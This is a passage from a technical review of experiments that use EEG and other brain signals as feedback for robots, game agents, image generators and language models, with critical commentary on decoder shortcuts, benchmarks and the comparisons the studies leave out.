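On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with scrambled labels as with real ones. MSHCL kept most of its accuracy, so some information about emotion probably carries over to new people and new films. Across comparisons, the corrected loss in accuracy ranged from 2 to 44 percentage points. These figures may understate the loss, because the earlier stages of the decoders were trained on every clip.

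DAEST had the best score on familiar clips, so a developer choosing by the usual test would have picked a decoder that was nearly useless on new ones. This matters for neural labels because an AI system keeps producing new outputs. Using viewers' own ratings as labels would weaken the shortcut, since two people could then give the same clip different labels. It wouldn't remove the shortcut, because people agree about many clips.

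### Eyes, faces and fingers

Some of the electrical activity in an EEG recording doesn't come from the brain. The front and back of the eye differ in voltage, so blinks and eye movements affect the electrodes, especially those near the forehead. Muscles in the face, jaw and neck also add electrical activity. If good cursor moves draw the eyes one way and bad ones draw them another, a decoder can learn to distinguish the moves by where the person looked rather than by brain activity.

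Software can remove much of this muscle activity, though rarely all of it. Removing it lowered Gherman and Zander's held-out scores for charged words and false statements by two or three points, so most of the accuracy in that experiment had another source. Muscle activity can also be useful. A frown may be a good sign that someone dislikes an answer, but a webcam can detect it more cheaply than an EEG cap.

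Button presses cause a subtler problem, because the brain starts preparing a hand movement before the hand moves, and this activity differs between the left and right hands. If "good" is always the right-hand button, a decoder can predict the answer from the planned movement. Any recording that runs up to the press is at risk, including the two-second segments in Zhang and colleagues' image experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly varying which button means "good" and showing the assignment only after the segment has ended.

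Visual differences are harder to remove, because quality and appearance often go together. For example, a robot that fails by throwing its block also moves faster than one that succeeds. Researchers can check for this problem by training a second decoder on only the unwanted information, such as eye movements or image brightness. If this decoder predicts the labels as well as the brain decoder does, there is no reason to think the brain signal added anything.

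### From cursor moves to conversation

A decoder of "agreement" would be much more useful if developers could calibrate it on a simple task and then use it in conversation. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tried this with two people in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*. They calibrated the decoders on a version of co-author Zander's cursor experiment, in which participants silently judged each move. The decoders distinguished good moves from bad ones with 67.4% accuracy for one person and 64.1% for the other. Accuracy above 56.2% was significantly better than chance.

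Each participant then talked with an AI agent for about 35 minutes. The agent showed pictures of ten scenes and spoke six sentences about each one. Some sentences ended with an expected word ("She chopped onions before adding them to the soup") and others with an unexpected one ("While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold"). After each sentence, the participant rated how expected the last word was.

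The decoder's output rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the final words. It had also fluctuated when the researchers ran it continuously over the cursor recordings used to train it. They therefore didn't test the conversations statistically.

Mihić Zidar and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is timing. The decoder was calibrated only on short segments that started when the cursor jumped, so it had never learned what brain activity looks like between events. In the conversation, it produced 50 scores a second, or about 105,000 in 35 minutes, for only 60 final words. They suggest that a working system would need a way to pick out the moments that matter, and add that people may keep evaluating things between the events that researchers mark.

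The other explanation is that the two tasks involve different judgements. A cursor moves either towards the target or away from it, while how well a word fits depends on its meaning, the grammar and the situation. The fluctuating output on the cursor task supports the timing explanation but doesn't rule out this one. Scoring only the segments that start at each final word would help to tell the two explanations apart. Even if the decoder had worked on the word task, that might not have shown that it detects agreement, because an unexpected word can be acceptable.

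Two other participants tested a decoder for mental workload, which was calibrated on subtraction problems and then used during a spoken spelling contest with an AI. Its output rose over the ten rounds for both people, but the rise was statistically significant for only one. Mihić Zidar and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder can transfer between tasks. However, the words got harder as each session went on, so drift or tiredness could have produced the same trend. Presenting easy and hard words in random order would have made the result much more convincing.

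In the 2025 report, Santaniello and colleagues also tested whether their fNIRS decoders transfer between tasks. Most did poorly on conditions outside the training data.

### How much does pretraining help?

EEG foundation models are the main attempt to reduce how much calibration decoders need. Developers first train a large model on thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG from many people, often by hiding parts of the signal and having the model fill them in. They then adapt it to a particular task with labelled recordings. They hope the model will already have learned what most people's EEG has in common.

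*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 30 foundation models and 25 ordinary decoders on 57 tasks. The foundation models did better on most tasks, but only slightly better on the two most relevant to human feedback.

| Balanced accuracy on new people | Best foundation model | Best ordinary decoder | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
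| Was the computer's feedback correct? | 68.7% | 66.2% | 50% |
| Positive, neutral or negative film clip (SEED) | 58.2% | 57.3% | 33% |

The feedback task uses recordings of people spelling words with a brain-controlled keyboard, where the computer shows the letter it selected, which is sometimes wrong. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) describes the dataset, which has 26 people with 340 trials each. About 71% of the trials belong to one class, so balanced accuracy is a fairer measure than plain accuracy.

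Error responses seem to transfer between people fairly well. The best score on the feedback task was 69.9% for people in the training data and 68.7% for new people. Pretraining hasn't closed the gap on SEED, where one foundation model scored 94.1% on people in the training data and 56.8% on new people. Part of that gap may come from the model recognising clips, since short segments of the same clip could end up in both the training and test sets of a within-person split.

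Other benchmarks also find modest benefits from foundation models. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 foundation models on 13 datasets, both on new people and after a short calibration. Specialist decoders trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks, and larger foundation models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. Adapting only the final layer often wasn't enough. Retraining just the last stage also worked less well in *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), where five foundation models beat a strong ordinary decoder, compared with seven when researchers retrained the whole model.

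Pretraining also helps less when labels are scarce. Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with identical ones that started from random settings. Pretraining improved average performance by 8.2% when the models were trained on all the labelled data, but by only 0.4% when they were trained on 2% of it. A new user who calibrates for just a few minutes provides few labels, so they may gain very little from pretraining.

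More unlabelled data helps. When Chen and colleagues increased one model's pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours, its average score on new people rose by 4.2 percentage points. If each 50-fold increase kept adding the same amount, another 4.2 points would require pretraining on 1.5 million hours of EEG.

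## Have brain signals helped robots and game-playing agents learn?

Most experiments that train a machine on brain signals use robots or simple games, where a wrong move is easy to see and produces a fairly recognisable EEG response. Agents usually learned faster with the signal than without it. But the comparison agents often had very little other guidance, and in the newest robot-arm experiments nobody watched the arm that learned.

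### From a viewer's reaction to a reward

Reinforcement learning is slow when the reward is sparse, meaning that the agent gets points only for finishing or failing the task. A robot that moves at random may never reach its goal, and so never get the reward it needs to learn which moves to repeat. Feedback on each move can let it learn before it reaches the goal. As in Kim's robot-arm experiment, a decoder estimates the probability p that the viewer's EEG contains an error-related potential after a move, and the system turns p into feedback on that move.

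The simplest feedback is a penalty. If p is above a cut-off, the agent loses a fixed number of points. A shaping term uses the probability itself, added to the task reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use

r_total = r_task + α·(0.5 − p)

where α is the weight of the brain signal. With α = 0.3, a move with an 80% chance of an error response costs the agent 0.09 points, and a move with a 10% chance earns it 0.12. A move at 50% earns nothing, so the signal has little effect when the decoder is unsure.

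The decoder's outputs can also serve as labels for training a second model to predict how a viewer would react to a move in a particular situation. Like the reward model in RLHF, this model can score moves that nobody has watched, but each of its training labels describes a single move rather than comparing two outputs.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose the decoder flags 70% of wrong moves and 30% of right ones, and each flag subtracts a point. A wrong move then loses 0.7 points on average and a right one loses 0.3, so the right move comes out 0.4 points ahead. With a perfect decoder, it would be 1 point ahead. The feedback favours the right move on average as long as the decoder flags a larger share of wrong moves than of right ones. An agent that tries a move once may easily learn the wrong lesson, but one that tries it fifty times in similar situations probably won't. By the earlier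 formula for random errors, about six such labels can replace one clean label.

The task reward also limits the harm from false flags. If they have taught a robot to avoid a corridor, it still earns the full task reward whenever it happens to reach the goal that way. Some researchers strengthen this effect by reducing the weight of the brain signal during training, so that the task reward eventually determines what the robot does.

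These protections can fail. Repetition doesn't remove systematic errors, such as flagging every good move near a wall as a mistake. Small penalties can also add up to more than the task reward. If success is worth 1 point and the only route includes 12 steps that each carry a 0.09-point penalty, the robot loses 1.08 points on the way and would score higher by staying where it is.

One kind of shaping term avoids this problem. It gives each situation a score Φ and adds γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount on future rewards. The terms along a route mostly cancel, so the best strategy stays the same even if the scores are wrong. Adding the decoder's output directly to the reward does not guarantee this.

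### The first experiments

*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2010 paper by Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez as an early example of using the decoded EEG response directly as a robot's reward. It also describes a 2015 experiment by Iturrate and others in which a system learned to navigate in one and two dimensions from brain signals. The two environments had only 8 and 13 possible locations because labels from people were difficult to collect.

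In 2017, researchers in Bremen tried a task in which only the person knew the right answer. The person made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm moved left, right or forward. The arm had to learn which gesture meant which movement. Its only reward came from the person's EEG, and was 1 if the decoder found no error response and 0 if it found one. Seven people worked live with a simulated arm and seven with a real one. The decoders reached balanced accuracies of 91% and 90% respectively, and the simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

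The participants with the real arm chose their gestures freely, so the computer had no list of correct answers to learn from. This makes the experiment good evidence that a live brain response can teach a robot something new. But the task had only three gestures and three movements, and the researchers had already trained the learning algorithm with a few examples and perfect simulated feedback. They didn't compare EEG with button presses.

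### Watching for 25 minutes

If the brain signal is the reward, someone has to watch the agent the whole time it learns, which can take many thousands of moves. Akinola and colleagues wanted to avoid this. Seven people watched a simulated robot steer past obstacles to a fixed goal, moving forward or turning left or right every 1.5 seconds.

Each person first watched about 600 random actions to calibrate the decoder, while a route-finding program supplied the right answers. Then they watched the robot live for 25 minutes, and the decoder labelled 1,000 actions. A small neural network learned from these labels which actions were likely to get a good reaction, and the robot took the action the network currently rated highest.

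In the last stage, the robot learned without a viewer, from a sparse reward of +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. The network trained on brain signals steered the robot in 80% of attempts at first, falling to zero by the middle of training. The network only had to bring the robot to the goal often enough for the robot to learn from the sparse reward, so the network's mistakes didn't have to persist in the robot's final behaviour.

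The method worked for the five people whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate and failed for the other two, whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate. A few percentage points matter because, if the errors are random, 1,000 labels are worth about 116 clean ones at 67% accuracy, 40 at 60%, and only 14 at 56%. Akinola and colleagues also tested artificial labels with known error rates and found that labels needed to be at least 60% accurate to be useful.

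The robot with only the sparse reward hardly learned the task, so almost any useful hint would have improved its performance. With a richer reward that also counted its distance and direction from the goal, the robot solved the task without EEG. The task was also narrow, since the robot always started within the same 20-centimetre square. The experiment shows that live EEG can make up for a sparse reward, but it had no button-press comparison, so it doesn't show that EEG is a good way to do so.

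### Learning from sample games

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues tested five people on three grid games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a target. In Catch, a simplified version of an Atari game, a cart catches a falling egg. In Maze, the agent must find a fixed target on a 10-by-10 grid.

The first method subtracted points whenever the decoder detected an error response, and it used a label for every move the agent made during training. This sped up the agent's learning for all five people, but in Maze it required an average of 2,070 labels per person, or about 52 minutes of watching at one move every 1.5 seconds. Since each recording session lasted less than 15 minutes, these runs probably reused recorded responses.

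Their second method needed 76% fewer labels. Before training began, people watched up to 20 sample games, and the researchers used the decoded reactions to learn a reward function. They added it to the task reward with a weight of

β = 3·e^(−n/80)

where n is the number of games the agent has played. The weight falls from 3 to 1.1 after 80 games and to 0.02 after 400. The agent learned 2.25 times as fast as one without human feedback. People had watched live games, but not the games that the agent played while it was learning.

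Xu and colleagues expected some labels to be wrong. They based their reward function on the assumption that a viewer usually favours the best move but sometimes approves of others, so one odd label doesn't change the function much. They compared this reward function with an ordinary neural network fitted to the same labels, using data from two people whose decoders were 71% and 78% accurate. Agents learned faster with their method in both cases. Combining the two rewards with a decreasing weight also made training much more stable than simply adding them.

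The decoder transferred fairly well between games. On Maze, it reached an AUROC of 0.89 when calibrated on Maze itself, 0.81 when calibrated on Catch, and only 0.69 when calibrated on Wobble. Even the Wobble result is better than that of the attempt to transfer a decoder from cursor movements to conversation, probably because all three games consist of sudden moves on a grid.

### Is EEG better than a button?

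Xu and colleagues also compared EEG labels with key presses. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge each move of an agent in a maze. They removed people who had labelled fewer than half of the moves, which left 187 of the 281 responses.

| Maze labels | Right moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, one move every 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% |
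| Keys, one move every 0.5 seconds | 56% | 22% |
| EEG, one move every 1.5 seconds | 70% | 73% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that EEG gives better labels, but the key-press group worked online without supervision, while the EEG group worked in a laboratory. Missed key presses also seem to have counted as mistakes. An attentive person should be able to spot more than half of the wrong moves in a simple maze, so the key-press group's low score may be mostly due to inattention.

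The half-second result is more interesting because people clearly struggled to press keys that fast. But EEG might not have done much better. The decoder used 800 milliseconds of EEG after each move, so at that pace the next move would have appeared before the 800 milliseconds were up. Xu and colleagues compared only the labels and did not test how well agents learned from the key presses.

Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) compared the trained agents in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*. They used dry electrodes, which need no gel and are quicker to put on. In a first experiment with 16 people, their best decoder had an average AUROC of 0.84 with dry electrodes and 0.91 with gel. The drop is noticeable but may be acceptable for a cap that people put on often.

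Six other people then trained a simulated robot arm to carry a block around a wall to a target. Three gave feedback live through a dry EEG cap and three by pressing keys. Each person supplied 1,000 labels, which the researchers used to guide the arm's early attempts, much as Akinola and colleagues had done. The researchers also tested the key-press method with 30% of the answers deliberately reversed. The arm's final performance was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 meant it reached the target every time by the shortest route.

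| Feedback | Final scores, one per person |
|---|---|
| EEG | 0.59, 0.33, 0.60 |
| Keys | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 |
| Keys with 30% of answers reversed | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 |
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.23 |

Vukelić and colleagues describe the EEG results as comparable to explicit feedback. That is reasonable for two of the three people in the EEG group. However, different people used the two methods, and three per group are too few to detect a moderate difference. Reversing 30% of the key presses had little effect for two people, so performance on this task may not distinguish good feedback from mediocre feedback.

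The highest EEG score also came from the worst decoder, whose AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. That estimate comes from only about 60 movements, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.68. Alternatively, almost any consistent guide may help the arm explore better than random movement does. Training an arm on shuffled EEG labels would test this. If that arm also scored about 0.6, the improvement would have little to do with the viewer's judgement.

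In a virtual reality study, Gehrke and colleagues (2025) had a learning agent adjust the touch feedback that people felt when they handled virtual objects, using either their explicit ratings or the output of an EEG decoder. The agent performed about equally well with both. Personal preference matters more in this task than in a maze, because the best setting depends on the user's experience. But people could easily rate the touch feedback, so the result doesn't show that EEG added anything to the ratings.

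### Helping a robot during the task

A brain signal can also help an agent without training it. In *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chen and Lin built a simulated robot that searches an 11-by-11 grid for a target but can detect it only from an adjacent square. A person watches the robot and can see the whole grid. After each move, a decoder estimates whether the person's EEG contained an error response, and the robot uses this estimate as another sensor reading.

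The researchers trained the robot entirely on simulated error responses, which were wrong at a fixed rate. Its memory let it combine reports from several moves. If a move is equally likely to be good or bad and the decoder is 70% accurate, one error report makes it 70% likely that the robot is going the wrong way. A second independent report about the same direction raises this to 84%. The robot learned to behave in roughly this way. When the reports were less than 80% accurate, it waited for more evidence than a single error report before turning around.

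Training with imperfect reports also made the robot better at handling errors. When only 70% of the reports were correct, a robot trained on perfect reports needed about 40 steps to find the target, while one trained on reports that were 75% accurate needed about 27.

Wang and colleagues report that, compared with no error signal, the robot finished 14.1% faster with simulated users at 70% accuracy and 14.9% faster with real users who watched live. Their average step counts for simulated users suggest larger reductions, of 32% without obstacles and 20% with them. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the brain signal with a button press.

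The result for real users applies only to people whose brain signals could be decoded accurately. Of the sixteen participants, seven fell below the required 70% decoding accuracy and two dropped out because of battery problems, which left seven for the live test. The robot also gets no lasting benefit from the signal, because it needs a person watching every time it searches. That could suit someone who is already supervising a robot, but it doesn't reduce the human attention the robot needs.

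### Robot arms and recorded brains

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025) also reports the robot-arm experiment in Kim's thesis. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward and in none with the sparse reward. With a dense reward, which also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path, it succeeded in 54%. Of the three weights tested for the brain signal, 0.7 worked best.

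The November paper by Kim, Shin and Jang used the centred formula above on a similar task with longer training. The best weight this time was 0.3.

| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

With a weight of 0.5, the arm succeeded less often than it did without any brain signal, though it also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that giving a noisy signal a heavy weight makes the arm too cautious. That fits the earlier example, in which many small penalties add up to more than the reward for success.

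The exact best weight is uncertain because the results varied widely. At a weight of 0.3, the success rate averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The largest possible for that average is about 0.48, so the arm must have succeeded almost every time in some tests and almost never in others. The differences between weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 may therefore be due to chance. The number of collisions varied even more.

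The July and November weights aren't directly comparable either. The July reward was 1 − p, which is always 0.5 higher than the November one. This constant makes no difference if every attempt lasts equally long, but if success ends an attempt early, it rewards the arm for continuing instead of finishing.

Kim and colleagues then fixed the weight at 0.3 and tested a separate decoder for each of the 12 people in the dataset, with five training runs per person. For nearly everyone, the arm learned faster than it did with the sparse reward, even when the decoder was moderately accurate. Each decoder had been trained on data from the other 11 people, so these gains didn't require personal calibration.

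This is useful evidence about how much decoder noise a learning algorithm can tolerate. It is weaker evidence about whether a person could teach the arm, because nobody in the dataset ever saw the simulated arm. A replayed recording is informative only if the system plays an error response when the arm makes a mistake and a normal response when it doesn't, and only the simulator has the information needed to choose between them. Kim and colleagues describe feeding the decoder time-aligned segments, but neither paper explains how the recordings were matched to the arm's actions.

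If the simulator selected the recordings, the arm was learning from the simulator's own evaluation, with noise added by the decoder. The dense reward in the July paper gave the arm similar information directly, and it worked better. If the recordings played in their original order, the reward was unrelated to what the arm was doing, and the faster learning must have another cause.

Replay also makes it easy to overlook how long a person would have to watch. The November experiment trained the arm for 250,000 steps, with a decoder output at each one. A live viewer judging one step every 1.5 seconds, the pace Akinola and colleagues used, would need about 104 hours. A practical version would have to learn from far fewer reactions.

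### Who was watching?

| Experiment | Source of the brain responses | Compared with | Button-press comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture-controlled arm (2017) | Live | The arm's earlier performance | No |
| Akinola and colleagues | Live for 1,000 actions, then no viewer | Sparse and rich rewards | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Live for sample games; probably replayed for the penalty method | No human feedback | Labels only, from other people |
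| Vukelić and colleagues | Live for 1,000 actions, then no viewer | Sparse reward | Yes, with other people |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated in training, live in the final test | A robot without the error signal | No |
| Kim and colleagues, July | Replayed | Sparse and dense rewards | No |
| Kim and colleagues, November | Replayed | Sparse reward | No |

The live experiments provide reasonable evidence that error responses can speed up learning on small tasks. There is much less evidence that these responses are worth using when the viewer could press a button instead. A better test would have the same people judge the same moves with brain signals and with button presses, train an agent on each set of labels, and count calibration time. It would also include agents trained on shuffled brain labels, to check that the improvement comes from the viewer's reactions.

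### Why sudden errors work best

All of the live robot and game experiments used discrete actions, and most made the right action obvious. In Vukelić and colleagues' experiment, before the robot arm moved, a green arrow showed where it should go. In Wang and colleagues' grid, a one-second animation drew the viewer's attention, and then the robot jumped to the next square.

The error response follows the move by a few hundred milliseconds, so the decoder can analyse the right part of the recording. The viewer can recognise the mistake at once, so the response occurs at about the same time on each trial. As in the cursor experiment, having only a few possible actions lets the agent collect many noisy labels for each one.

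Even in a simple game, some mistakes are harder to detect from brain signals than others. In Xu and colleagues' study, the decoder was 77% accurate when the agent wrongly moved to a new square and 72% accurate when it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten mistakes it detected most accurately were moves. When nothing changes on the screen, the viewer has to notice that something should have happened, and different viewers may notice at different times.

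Smooth movement causes a similar problem. If a robot arm drifts gradually off course, there is no single moment when the error begins. One viewer may notice after half a second and another after two. The researchers in Bremen couldn't tell when people recognised a mistake by their robot, so they measured from the start of each movement and searched for the time windows that worked best. This was practical because the arm had only three fixed movements, each lasting no more than two seconds.

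Preferences are even harder to learn from EEG. Kim and colleagues suggest that a robot arm could use EEG to learn how much space people want it to leave around obstacles. But their decoder had learned only to detect robot errors, and an arm that passes slightly too close to a bottle hasn't clearly made one. Some people may not mind. To test the idea, researchers would need to record EEG from people watching the arm pass obstacles at different distances, ask which paths they prefer, and check whether the decoder can predict their answers when the arm makes no obvious mistake.

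## Have brain signals improved language and image models?

Chatbot answers and generated images rarely contain the sudden, obvious mistakes that make EEG feedback suitable for robots. Researchers have still used brain signals to decide when to regenerate an image, to label text for training, and to give a language model data to predict. Several of these systems improved, but the experiments give little reason to think brain signals work better than cheaper kinds of feedback.

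### An image generator that tries again

Zhang and colleagues built the most complete system and calibrated its decoders on ten people's button presses. The best decoder, the pretrained EEG foundation model LaBraM, reached 80.7% accuracy. A much simpler classifier using hand-designed features of brain rhythms reached 77.4%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on pretraining.

When the decoder detects dissatisfaction, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, rewrites the prompt up to five times to stress whatever the image got wrong. With a prompt for seven ice cubes and three coins, the first image didn't match the request, but the final one did. The loop doesn't update any model's weights.

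Five people judged the results for seven image generators. The success rate is the share of images that they rated satisfactory by hand, so it doesn't include the decoder's output. All the published rates are multiples of 1/210, which fits five people judging 42 images each.

| Image generator | First image | After the loop | Redrawing alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
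| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| Wan2.2 | 33% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 71% |
| Seedream 3.0 | 55% | 92% | 83% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |

These gains are too large to be luck, but the main comparison is with the first image, and a system that gets up to five more attempts should beat one that gets a single attempt. The reported results and the appendix include no comparison with a loop that refines at random, always refines, or refines when the viewer presses a button. The appendix also mentions success rates of around 70–75% for the strongest commercial generators, which don't match the rates for either the first images or the final ones.

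Two explanations could explain the rise from 65% to 92%. One is that the rewriting alone caused it. If five rewrites produce a good image 92% of the time whatever the decoder's output, the system could rewrite every prompt five times and do just as well without the viewer's brain signals.

The other possibility is that rewriting doesn't help and the decoder merely picks a good image from several attempts. The last column of the table shows the success rate that selection alone could produce. The figures assume that every new image is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the decoder is right 81% of the time about both good and bad images. In each round, GPT-4o Image then has about a 52% chance of producing a good image that the decoder accepts, a 7% chance of producing a bad one that it accepts, and a 41% chance of needing another round. Adding up the rounds, and keeping the sixth image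 whether or not the decoder accepts it, gives an 88% chance of ending with a good image.

This calculation overstates how much redrawing alone would help, because a generator that fails on a prompt once will often fail on it again. Stable Diffusion XL also improved much more than redrawing alone would explain, so the rewriter probably helped there. But for three of the generators, including GPT-4o Image, the calculation comes within about four percentage points of the real result even though it assumes no benefit from rewriting.

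Zhang and colleagues argue that scores rose steadily over the five rounds, so the EEG must be guiding the system rather than triggering random restarts. A steady rise doesn't establish this. Scores would also rise steadily if the rewriter improved the prompt a little each time, or if each round gave the system another chance to draw a good image and stop. Four further versions of the loop would separate the possibilities:

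| What decides whether to try again | What a comparison with EEG would reveal |
|---|---|
| Chance, at the same average rate as the decoder | Whether the decoder's choices matter |
| Nothing; the system always makes five rewrites | Whether stopping early helps |
| The viewer's button press | How much the decoder's errors cost |
| A vision-language model checking the image against the prompt | Whether the system needs a viewer at all |

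The last comparison may be the hardest for EEG to win, because the system already contains a model that can describe an image's defects, and using it to check for them would be a small extra step. For a user who can't press a button, though, the EEG loop only has to outperform the versions that use no input from the user.

### What was the decoder detecting?

The task was fairly close to error detection. Many of the test prompts specified numbers of objects, positions or written words, so an image could be clearly right or wrong. The researchers also dropped images with inconsistent ratings, so the 81% figure mostly measures how well EEG separates clear successes from clear failures. A decoder might do much worse when comparing two attractive pictures that differ in style.

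The satisfaction decoder might also be responding to how the image looks. Failed images tend to look different from successful ones, with garbled lettering or extra objects, and EEG contains a lot of visual information. *MindAlign* (2026) lists earlier decoders that could identify which image a person had viewed 48% to 53% of the time. Such scores usually depend on averaging responses to repeated viewings of the same image. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) describes a standard dataset for this research, in which each of 200 test images appears 80 times. Averaging 80 responses cuts random noise by a factor of about nine. A single response contains much less visual detail, but a satisfaction decoder only has to detect a crude difference between two groups of images.

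Each participant saw each prompt–image pair in only one trial, so a decoder fitted to that person couldn't succeed just by memorizing pictures and their labels. It could still learn what failed images generally look like. Images made from the same prompt or by the same generator may share a flaw, so a strict test would keep them together in either the training set or the test set.

A better experiment would show the same picture with different prompts. For example, a picture of seven ice cubes matches the prompt "seven ice cubes" but not "eight ice cubes". A decoder that detects only what is in the picture will give the same output for both prompts, but if it detects whether the picture satisfied the viewer, its output should change.

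Zhang and colleagues tested which electrodes mattered. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.9% without the frontal electrodes, which they interpret as a sign of evaluation in the prefrontal cortex. But most of the accuracy remained, and electrodes near areas that process vision also did well. The frontal electrodes are also the closest to the eyes and forehead. For the best decoder, the appendix describes filters that kept frequencies up to 75 cycles per second, a range in which muscle activity is strong, and it lists no step for removing eye or muscle signals. Some of the frontal contribution could therefore come from eye or facial muscle activity.

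Their evidence that the accuracy didn't come from hand movements is stronger. The segments ended 0.3 seconds before the button press. That alone wouldn't have been enough to rule out movement signals, because the brain can start preparing a movement more than a second in advance. But removing the central electrodes, which lie over the areas that control movement, also lowered accuracy less than removing any other group.

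Timing the segments from the button press creates another possible shortcut for a decoder. A viewer may spot a missing coin immediately but need several seconds to confirm that everything is right. The "unsatisfied" segments would then come sooner after the image appeared, and the decoder could tell the classes apart by how long the person had been looking.

### Generating faces from brain responses

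Researchers were steering image generators with EEG several years before Zhang and colleagues built their system. *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020) used brain signals as feedback to make a generator produce images matching what a participant had in mind. *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images* (Spapé, Davis and colleagues, 2021) then applied the approach to attraction, which people recognise easily but find hard to explain.

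They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Nearby lists produce similar faces, so the system can look for a list that fits a viewer's taste without changing the GAN. In a simple version of the method, a person looks at many faces, a decoder sorts the responses into "attractive" and "other", and the computer calculates

d = average list for "attractive" faces − average list for the others

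Adding a multiple of d to any face's list should make that face more attractive to this person. If the two groups are the same size and the decoder is right with probability p for both, random errors shrink the expected result to (2p − 1)·d, which still points in the same direction. Systematic errors, such as the bias towards bright images in the earlier example, change the direction.

Wells, in *Why A.I. knows who you find attractive better than you do*, puts the method's accuracy at 83%. That figure is for portraits built from many responses, so it doesn't mean that a decoder can tell from a single response whether someone finds a face attractive. The result is still more interesting than detecting wrong object counts, because attraction has no correct answer for researchers to supply. In the University of Helsinki's account, Spapé suggests that the technique might also reveal stereotypes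 or implicit bias. Brain data could offer information about these that ratings don't, but researchers would need separate evidence of the bias to know that the decoder had found it.

The group has also used EEG for recommendations. In *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021) inferred preferences from EEG and used them for collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar tastes have liked.

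A convincing portrait is weak evidence that the EEG contributed, because a trained GAN makes convincing portraits from almost any list of numbers. Li and colleagues raised a similar concern about several systems said to turn EEG into pictures of what people saw or thought, since a capable generator can produce good pictures even when the EEG decoding is flawed. It would be stronger evidence if viewers preferred portraits made from their own EEG responses to portraits made from someone else's responses or from shuffled labels.

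*EEGFaceSem* (Ma, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a large dataset from some of the same researchers, shows how well this kind of decoding works on single responses. It contains EEG recordings of 30 people watching generated faces that changed every half second. Before each task, the researchers named a feature, such as blond hair, and participants silently noted the faces that had it, 20 out of every 70, without pressing any buttons. The table shows the AUROC of the best overall decoder, with chance at 0.5.

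| Feature to look for | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Smiling | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Blond hair | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Old | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Average of eight features | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Decoders trained on 28 people and tested on someone new did slightly better than decoders trained and tested on the same person, probably because 28 people supply far more training data than one. The result on new people is much better than the one Santaniello and colleagues got, and the sudden appearance of each face surely helped.

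However, participants in this experiment did not have to like any of the faces. Ma and colleagues describe the responses as including attention and the P300, which is expected when people search for faces that make up less than a third of the total. A participant who silently notes attractive faces might produce the same response as one who notes blond ones. The decoder would then be detecting that a face matches what the viewer is looking for, which can be useful feedback but depends on the viewer having a clear target.

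The dataset would allow a check for visual shortcuts, because a blond face is a target in the blond-hair task and a non-target in the dark-hair task. A decoder trained on the first task and tested on the second should keep working if it has learned to recognise targets, but get the answers backwards if it has learned to recognise hair colour. Ma and colleagues' benchmark trains and tests its decoders within a single task, so its scores don't show which they learned.

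### Training GPT-2 on EEG-informed labels

In one experiment, brain data helped train a language model's weights. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) used existing recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews and judging whether each was positive, neutral or negative. Harada and Oseki paired the sentences, counted the positive one as preferred, and trained a decoder to score it higher. The decoder, an open language model called Llama-3-8B, received each word along with the EEG recorded while the reader looked at it.

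| Input to the decoder | Accuracy on held-out sentences |
|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

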